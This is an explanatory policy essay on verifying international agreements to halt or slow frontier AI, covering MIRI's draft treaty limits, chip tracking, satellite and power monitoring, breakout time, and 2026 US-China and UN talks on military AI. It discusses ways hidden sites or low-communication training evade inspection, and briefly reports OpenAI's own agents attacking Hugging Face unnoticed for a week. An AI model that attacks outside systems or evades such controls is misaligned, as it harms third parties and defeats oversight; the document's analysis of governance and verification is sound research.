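Companies are slightly easier to restrain than state programmes, mainly because their sites are easier to inspect. A data centre that serves ordinary customers contains fewer state secrets than a weapons laboratory, so inspectors can see more before the host government feels threatened. That advantage will shrink as armed forces move more of their work onto company computers. If governments took over their leading companies to win a race, it would also be harder to verify an agreement to end it.

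AI makes Coe and Vaynman's problem worse in two ways. If a small lead could become decisive, a successful cheater would gain a great deal, so an agreement would need more inspection. Their theory also assumes that a country can always prove its compliance by giving inspectors enough access. This is reasonable for missiles, but an inspector with full access to an AI model might still not know what it can do, since even its developers often don't. An agreement would have to limit something easier to measure, such as computing power, even though that is only a rough guide to danger.

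Home-made AI projects are more like gene editing than like a weapons programme. Laws and the disapproval of other researchers may discourage most people from dangerous work, but they will not stop everyone. These restraints would be enough only while a single breach could do limited harm.

### What is wrong with nuclear analogies

Much writing on AI governance starts from the NPT or the IAEA. Gibbons argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. A nuclear weapon does harm directly, when a leader decides to use it, whereas a company may release a model without intending any harm, and the damage comes later from users it doesn't know. She cites two other experts who find no nuclear equivalent to the public release of a powerful, general tool that its users can improve.

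Her objection is strongest against plans for an AI version of the IAEA that would keep track of models. Nuclear inspectors can detect a theft of uranium by weighing what remains. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so an inspector who checked the store would find nothing missing.

Gibbons does think the comparison is useful in one respect, because it shows how much can depend on one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve a launch, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first. A rule requiring several people to approve a dangerous release could apply to AI too, even though software and bombs are physically different.

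Her criticism also doesn't apply to the problem of inspection, which affected battleships, bombers and Saddam's palaces as much as nuclear weapons. The nuclear comparison works better for chips than for models. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are physical objects that only a few factories can make, and nobody can copy them over the internet. But most chips are used for harmless civilian work, as the airliner factories of the 1920s were, so inspectors would have to find out how the chips were being used as well as count them.

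## What an agreement to stop or slow AI would contain, and how it would be checked

Inspectors would need to learn different things about chips depending on what governments had agreed to. A halt would stop everyone from making general-purpose AI more capable, though existing systems could keep running. A cap would forbid only training runs above a certain size. A coordinated slowdown would let AI keep improving, but no faster than an agreed timetable allowed. Governments could also jointly own a single AI developer, as a group of mostly European countries owns the physics laboratory CERN.

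| Agreement | What it forbids | What remains legal |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Training more capable general-purpose models, and research that would help anyone do so | Running existing models, and building AI for narrow tasks |
| Cap | Training runs above a fixed amount of compute | Smaller runs, including those that use better methods |
| Coordinated slowdown | Passing an agreed level of ability before an agreed date | Progress up to that level |
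| Joint international project | Nothing, unless its members also give up rival projects | Whatever its members agree to build together |

As methods improve, a training run of the permitted size produces a better model, so a cap on run size doesn't halt AI progress, even if it appears to in the first year. Governments that want a real halt have to restrict research as well.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a detailed plan for a slowdown. It recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In the group's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if they do not intervene. Under the plan's timetable, as summarised in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human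 experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computers, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. The plan would also spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

A joint project does not by itself restrain any country. Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954, partly because large particle accelerators were too expensive for most of them to build alone. Each member has one vote and pays according to its national income. CERN never stopped the United States or the Soviet Union from building their own accelerators. Intelsat, which a group of mostly Western countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, gave its heaviest users the largest shares. It came a little closer to restraint, because its later treaty required members to consult it before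 setting up a separate international satellite system.

A joint AI project would end the race only if its members closed their own frontier projects, much as the Baruch Plan would have replaced national atomic plants. The joint project would then have most of the dangers of a single national one, though several governments would have to agree before anyone could misuse it.

### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

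In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) drafted a complete treaty for a halt, with commentary on each of its fifteen articles. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable and want a halt that could last for decades, but admit that governments are not yet willing to agree to one.

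The draft sets its main limits in training compute:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

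The frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used in earlier examples is 500 times the main limit. Even DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal. Covenant-72B, the largest of the volunteer runs compared earlier, would have needed approval. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained, so they set the compute limit low to leave a margin for error.

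Other proposals are much more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a numerical compute limit. The bans in those four start at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range.

MIRI's draft also limits chips, because inspectors can find them more easily than computations. Anyone may keep up to 16 H100s, which are Nvidia data-centre chips, or other chips with the same total computing power and memory, without supervision. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyist would reach the limit. Larger groups of chips must be in registered sites that inspectors can visit, and chips in separate buildings count as one group if they are networked to work together. Owners keep their chips, but those with only a few dozen may have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

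The chip limit supports the compute limit by making an illegal run very slow. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision the treaty uses as its standard. If a training run achieves 40% of that, 16 chips perform

16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

Sixteen chips would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in about five years. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50% utilisation and less precise arithmetic that runs twice as fast. On either calculation, someone with 16 unsupervised chips could easily break the rule on approval but would need years to break the ban.

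Countries would have 120 days to find, register and consolidate every group of more than 16 chips. This looks optimistic, since finding the smallest groups would take two years, according to the draft's appendix. Under the appendix's schedule, monitoring would start on the first day at sites with more than 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, by day 10 at sites with more than 1,000, and by day 100 at sites with more than 100. Most of the world's AI chips are in a few very large sites, so inspectors would cover most chips early.

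### How better methods erode the limits

As the falling cost of training showed, the compute needed for a given ability has dropped about threefold a year. If that continued under a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a legal run would match a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 after

ln(500) / ln(3) = 6.21 / 1.10 ≈ 5.7 years.

The chip limit would become less effective at the same rate. To give the same protection, it would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to look for gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

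Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to almost two years of ordinary progress. Governments have time to lower the limits when the compute needed falls steadily, but a jump like this might come without warning.

The draft therefore also restricts research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, better AI chips, and methods for training across scattered sites, which would help people avoid inspection. A technical body would decide which restricted projects could continue under supervision and which to ban. Work on a single application, such as medical diagnosis or weather forecasting, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

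If these restrictions slowed the improvement in methods from threefold to twofold a year, the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would last nine years instead of 5.7. At 1.3-fold a year it would last almost 24. Nobody knows how much a ban would slow research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) informally guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most researchers and investors obey the law. That may be right for companies, but a government that decided to cheat could protect its researchers from prosecution.

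Governments have restricted research before. Under a 1946 American law, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private laboratory. AI research would be harder to restrict, because thousands of people already know how to build frontier models and the useful ideas are often short. Restricting it would also let officials decide what mathematicians and programmers may study. Scher and colleagues accept that this is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to make a halt last.

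### Who decides, and what happens to violators and outsiders

The draft gives most power to an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. The council acts only when all its members agree, and any member can veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the limits for 30 days without the council's approval.

The requirement that every council member agree is a serious weakness. A country that suspects a secret site can ask for a challenge inspection, and the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's approval. But because approval must be unanimous, the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Either could also block a formal finding that it had broken the treaty, as the Soviet Union could at the UN Security Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stronger on paper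 because a member cannot refuse a challenge inspection, although no country has yet requested one.

The two leading powers would therefore rely mainly on watching each other. Both would have inspectors at registered sites, and the technical body would have to give both everything it learned. If one found credible evidence that the other was building superintelligence, the treaty would let it act without the council's permission. Sanctions and diplomacy are supposed to come first. As a last resort, a member could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, but could not use the violation to justify taking territory or changing a government. The other members would promise in advance not to retaliate against an attack that follows these rules, though a nuclear power under attack might not keep that promise. The treaty thus adds a published limit to the deterrence described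 in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

Countries outside the treaty would face the same threats, because a halt among only a few countries would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. Members would normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them, though outsiders could still rent monitored computers. Access to chips would give outsiders a strong reason to join.

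To leave, a member would have to give a year's notice and, before leaving, remove or disable its large groups of chips and advanced chipmaking equipment. North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows why the draft includes this rule, but also why it might fail. A government determined to build the forbidden technology has little reason to give up its equipment first.

Because nobody expects governments to accept all of this at once, the draft's appendix suggests starting with undemanding steps. The United States and China would first promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets, and would begin research on inspection methods. They would then tell each other in advance about very large training runs and exchange confidential lists of data centres. Next they would negotiate limits and test the inspections before the full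 treaty took effect. The early steps would be useful even if the treaty never followed, because each country would know more about what the other was building.

### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the essential parts and equipment. TSMC in Taiwan produces nearly all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at those companies could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered site. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access there too.

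Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data on 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Most of the rest probably belong to ordinary businesses, but perhaps a million have no known owner, about seven times the 145,000 needed for the frontier run in an earlier example. These million are probably scattered among many owners, though a state might have collected some. Scher and colleagues think between 100,000 and a million H100s have been smuggled into China.

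### Looking at sites from inside and from above

Governments could immediately send inspectors to known data centres to count the chips, seal the equipment and install cameras that would show whether anyone takes chips away. The IAEA already uses cameras and seals this way at nuclear plants, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide. Inspectors can also confirm that a machine is switched off. But a chip used to answer customers' questions looks much the same as one used to train a forbidden model, so inspectors cannot tell from visits alone what the chips are doing.

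Satellites can help find sites that a country has not declared. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look odd beside such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that searches satellite images for data centres. In tests, it found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four sites below that size. They warn that this is only one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

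Electricity records have the same weakness. A power company can easily notice a constant load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night, so inspectors would have to visit many of these sites to find one data centre.

How much this matters depends on where the treaty sets its limit. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach the limits in three of the proposed bans, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

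| Hidden H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 4 weeks | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 weeks | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Satellite monitoring alone would probably be enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP for some years, because any site small enough to escape detection would need most of a decade to exceed it. But a site that satellites would probably miss could exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within a month. The lower limit leaves a larger margin against dangerous models, but governments would also need chip records and informants to enforce it. If they chose the higher limit, they would have to trust that nobody could build anything catastrophic with a thousand times as much compute.

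### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors could slow the connections between groups of chips, which would hinder training one model across several groups but still let the chips run a chatbot. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips that communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. Groups training a model together would have to exchange corrections to all its weights at every step. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, that is 200 gigabytes per step. A line that carries one megabyte a second would need more than two days for each exchange, but it could carry about 200,000 words of chatbot text every second.

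This could work with small changes to existing equipment, but better methods of training over the internet would undermine it. The methods in Covenant-72B cut the traffic such training needs more than 4,000-fold. MIRI's draft agreement would therefore restrict research on this kind of training, even though volunteer projects are still far behind the frontier.

Companies could also add monitoring devices to the chips or beside them. The time a chip takes to answer signals from several known places might show roughly where it is. A chip might also stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. A separate secure processor could record samples of a chip's memory and compare them with the work its owner had declared. Scher and Thiergart thought one version of this processor could be ready for existing chips in under two years. Other estimates for devices that could resist a skilled government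 run from two to five years. Someone would still have to find the chips first, because the owner of a hidden chip could leave the device off.

Data centres could keep a log of every job, and inspectors could repeat some of them to see whether they got the same results. If 5% of the entries were false and inspectors repeated 50 at random, their chance of finding at least one false entry would be

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

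They would need a computer that both countries trusted not to leak secrets or falsify the result, and no such computer exists yet.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) organises such checks into six layers. One uses the chips' own features, and the other five use separate devices or people. Oxford University's *Verification for International AI Governance* (Ben Harack and colleagues, 2025) describes most of the same checks. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the Oxford report omits rerunning declared computing jobs but includes inspectors, satellite images, power records and whistleblowers.

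Several layers of checks are useful if they fail for different reasons. Three independent checks that each miss half of all violations would together miss only one in eight. But visits, monitoring devices and repeated jobs would all miss an undeclared site, because they work only on chips that inspectors know about.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Research needs far fewer chips than training a frontier model. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers could have worked out about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100 chips. There is no known way to find every group of chips that small, so governments would have to learn about forbidden research mostly from people.

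Scher and colleagues list 28 ways to check a research ban or make breaking it harder. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work look best for finding secret projects, and both are available now. The American financial regulator pays informants between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion in total. An AI treaty could add asylum for informants and their families. Inspectors could also interview leading researchers and ask where former colleagues now work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so keeping track of the most important researchers might be feasible.

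At companies that declare their work, AI programs could read new code and alert a human inspector only when they found something suspicious. This would reveal fewer trade secrets than giving foreign inspectors the code, though someone would have to prove that the programs had seen all of it and that nobody had tricked them. Inspectors could also check approved training runs for unfamiliar methods, which might expose secret research. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team might want to test its ideas on a large registered cluster.

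These checks work much less well once AI can do most of the research. A secret project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model, but few people who might reveal it. This is a strong argument for stopping before AI reaches that point, and a problem for *AI 2040*, which does not pause until AI is as good as top human experts. By then, inspectors would have to monitor what existing models were doing as well as the training of new ones.

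| Check | Available in late 2026? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | Partly, since full tracking needs the manufacturers' cooperation | Smuggled chips, and chips sold before tracking began |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Yes, if the host country agrees | What the chips are computing |
| Satellites and power records | Yes, for sites above about 10 megawatts | Small or well-hidden sites |
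| Slower connections between chips | Nearly | Training methods that need little communication |
| Devices in or beside chips | Only in weak versions | Chips that inspectors have not found |
| Repeating declared jobs | No | Undeclared jobs |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Yes | Small loyal teams, and research done by AI |

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart wrote that most of the verification methods they studied needed years of development. They thought more access could often make up for missing technology, for instance by keeping inspectors permanently in a data centre. That is true as a technical matter, but a government that would accept a sealed device might well refuse to have foreign officials stationed beside its most valuable computers.

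### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party takes to reach the forbidden capability after its first violation. Inspections are useful only if other countries can detect the violation and act on it within that time.

Suppose that an agreement has frozen AI at the 2025 frontier and that the forbidden capability needs ten times as much compute, 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. A country expels the inspectors and starts training on a million registered H100s. The run takes

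5 × 10²⁷ / (10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 145 days.

On these assumptions, if preparing the computers takes two months, an open break with registered chips has a breakout time of a little under seven months, and everyone knows about the violation from the first day. A secret site with 10,000 H100s would need about 40 years for the same training run. But if secret research had made training nine times more efficient, equivalent to two years of ordinary progress, the open run would take only 16 days.

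Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because the world would lose too many harmless uses of AI, but their draft lets the council limit how many chips companies make each year.

Gan shows why that power might matter. In his model, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to pause, but both keep adding computers. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. Two years later it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have many more chips. That leaves less time to detect cheating, so countries have to pay for more monitoring to deter it, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In his main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends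 the agreement to 31.8 months, far short of the five-year pause in *AI 2040*.

These figures are illustrative. Gan took several of his inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements. He also assumed that computing power doubles every six months, and made assumptions about what each government would gain or lose. The general result is easier to believe than the dates. If chips accumulate during a pause, each country can break out faster at the end than at the beginning. A long pause therefore needs limits on chip production or much cheaper inspections.

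The official procedures in MIRI's draft agreement would probably be fast enough. An accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. But governments may then take much longer to decide what to do, as the United States did over Russia's alleged breach of the INF Treaty.

### Objections to a halt

**A state could hide a data centre.** Scher considers this the hardest problem in checking a research ban, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Supporters of a treaty reply that a site of that size needs builders, engineers and a large power supply, and that any of the people involved might talk. They add that if inspectors tracked all new chips, the hidden ones could not be replaced as they wore out or became obsolete. This reply is fairly convincing if the site has to run for years, but much weaker if a few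 weeks of computing would be enough. That is one reason supporters want an agreement before methods improve further and states start building secret sites.

**Small groups would keep developing AI.** MIRI's draft largely accepts this. The hobbyist in an earlier example used 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to adapt a model, less than a thousandth of the amount that requires approval. People would also keep the open-weight models they had already downloaded. The draft relies on small groups being unable to get much further without new methods from large laboratories. That is reasonable for now, but it would fail if someone found a way to build AI with far less computing power, and no inspection system in these proposals would reliably detect that person.

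**The world would lose the benefits of better AI.** Under a halt, people could still use existing models, and governments could approve larger runs for medicine and other narrow purposes. But they would give up whatever more general systems might have discovered, and for a sick person a delay of decades could be fatal. A slowdown would sacrifice fewer of these benefits. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the notes to an interview with Kokotajlo, describes a slowdown in which economic growth still roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. These figures come from a scenario and are very uncertain. A slowdown would also carry a risk, because AI that could change the economy so much could probably do forbidden research.

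**The enforcer would have too much power.** Under MIRI's draft, the American and Chinese governments could watch researchers, ration chips and attack countries outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues reply that an unrestrained race could leave superintelligence under the control of ten people or fewer, which would be worse. They also expect the two governments to restrain each other, but that would protect Americans and Chinese better than anyone else. Other members could attend some discussions, but the council could amend the treaty without their consent. Scher also warns that governments could misuse some of the checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Giving other countries real votes and requiring independent judges to approve searches would reduce these dangers, but it would also let more people delay action when breakout time was short.

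## What governments and companies have agreed so far

No government has signed anything close to MIRI's draft treaty. Many of the international commitments on AI in place by early December 2026 concern its use by armed forces, such as commitments to keep a person involved in decisions to attack. Others protect human rights, or provide for talks and research on the dangers of AI. Hardly any of them limit how capable a company or state may make its AI. A country could keep every promise about military use and still train a superintelligence.

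Governments accept limits on use more easily because such limits barely weaken their position in the race, and most commanders want to control their own missiles anyway. Although easier to accept, these limits are harder to check. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether a person approved its target, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight.

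### Declarations on military AI

In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it revised that November. Nearly 60 governments have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing governments promise to test military AI throughout its service life, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the revised one left this out.

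Each government judges its own compliance. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth told commanders that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. The other governments had no procedure for asking whether the Pentagon still tested its systems as promised.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Support for its non-binding texts has shrunk.

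| Summit | Governments that endorsed the text | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60, including the United States and China | Israel declined, and the hosts did not invite Russia |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61, including the United States | China declined |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 present | The United States and China both declined |

The A Coruña text contained 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. It was more concrete than earlier texts, which may have deterred some governments. The Dutch defence minister said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

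China turned down the Seoul text, which mentioned human control of nuclear weapons. Two months later, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts. China may therefore have objected to the forum, or to other parts of the Seoul text, more than to the principle of human control.

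The Lima statement covers only the final decision to fire, so an AI system could still analyse radar signals and alert a president to incoming missiles. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported American missile launches, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A government could replace an officer in his role with software without breaking the Lima promise, as long as a person still gave the order to fire.

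### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

An autonomous weapon picks a target and attacks it without anyone approving that particular strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where. Not all such weapons use AI, and a drone flown entirely by remote control is not autonomous. The laws of war already apply to all autonomous weapons, so soldiers who use them must still distinguish civilians from combatants. Governments disagree about whether these weapons also need their own rules.

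Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members and separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In October 2026, 163 countries supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. But the convention works by consensus, so any one member can block a decision.

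Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting formal negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni, said members had settled on "develop" instead.

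Government experts now have two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair, because the members had never agreed to draft anything on the subject but have promised only to produce a text.

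The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has once banned a weapon before any army used it widely: blinding lasers, in 1995, when few armies saw a need for them. Autonomous drones are much more useful, especially where an enemy jams the radio link to the pilot.

Supporters of a ban could also negotiate a separate treaty outside the convention, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1997. This would avoid the veto, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently left it because they fear an invasion. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main producers might still discourage some sales and uses, but it would do little to restrain the race between those producers.

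### Summits on frontier AI

A separate series of summits has dealt with civilian AI. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The United States and China signed, but they promised only to study the danger and cooperate on it.

In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk in advance, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. This is one of the few commitments that could stop a training run. However, each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them, and it faces no penalty for judging wrongly.

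The later summits moved away from such limits. The Paris declaration of February 2025 was mostly about access, openness and sustainability, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. The New Delhi summit a year later also ended with a voluntary declaration.

Europe has written laws on AI, but they would not prevent a state from racing. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty protects human rights and democracy, but it exempts national defence and sets no limit on capability. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it also exempts military systems and sets no maximum model size.

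### The American-Chinese dialogue

The United States and China could do the most to slow the race between states, and in 2026 their leaders met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who runs the American side of the AI talks, said early on that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* also quotes his plan to write American practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world".

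At the September summit, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that the next exchange would take place by November. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

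The US-China AI dialogue is part of the trade talks. China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, says that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead it because they already lead the economic negotiations. Both are senior officials who meet often, but neither commands military forces or inspects laboratories. This arrangement also ties the dialogue to a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

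Bessent has said that the United States and China could discuss AI agents that nobody can control, and how to keep AI-assisted cyber and biological weapons away from terrorists and criminals (Yeni Şafak, *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). These are sensible topics to start with, because neither government gains if a third party gets such weapons.

#### What the incident channel would need

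Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Of the experts interviewed by the American broadcaster VOA, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson wanted both leaders to hear quickly about any incident that touched nuclear command systems.

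Triolo also noted that each government must first make its own companies report serious incidents. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the target had been a Chinese bank, the US government would have had nothing to report during that time, and the Chinese government might have been looking for an American military hacker. Emil Michael's planned warning system for the Super Intelligence Force could fill the American half of this gap.

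The Cold War offers a more complete model. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they signed an agreement to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. But a hotline does not guarantee that anyone will answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

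#### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods is the closest the two governments have come to discussing development. It could make both countries' models safer, but it would not require anyone to delay a model that failed the tests.

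Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first promise is broader. It would cover a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a sailor can react, while the second might allow thousands of small drone attacks. Later in the interview Bessent used the narrower version, saying that no major military operation should start without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

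The word "involved" is also vague. An officer who has to approve 100 targets an hour has 36 seconds for each, and may end up agreeing with whatever the machine recommends, as American Patriot crews did in 2003. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations unless governments say clearly which decisions must stay with people.

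According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the meeting mentions the agreement, so the agreement is weaker evidence of a shared commitment than the Lima statement, which both governments published. Rediff (2026) compares Bessent's version with that of Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. China's Foreign Ministry also recorded Trump calling for cooperation but described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

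The two governments' accounts differ on other points as well:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | China respects the American wording and is open to further discussion |
| First session | Officials presented the November talks as the first | The two sides held the first session in September |
| Main forum | Direct talks between the two countries | The United Nations, with direct talks alongside |
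| Military decisions | Both leaders agreed that humans must be involved | Xi called for AI to stay under human control |

The disagreement over names matters little by itself. Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* quotes Beijing's polite reply, which neither accepted nor refused the new term. The third row matters more. China has set up an international organisation for AI cooperation, and Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) repeats China's position that the UN should be the main channel. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？* notes that Reuters and the New York Times saw the September deal as closer to the narrower American approach. China's acceptance of the deal suggests that it wants some agreement with Washington even on American terms, though it may simply have thought it was giving up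 nothing.

### Competition alongside the talks

Trump has sent conflicting signals. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Afterwards he told a reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and he announced "joint guardrails" without saying what they were. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, also quotes him repeating that "whoever wins SI wins". These statements are compatible with each other if he wants a few rules between the two leading powers and none written by anyone else, but they are not compatible with a halt.

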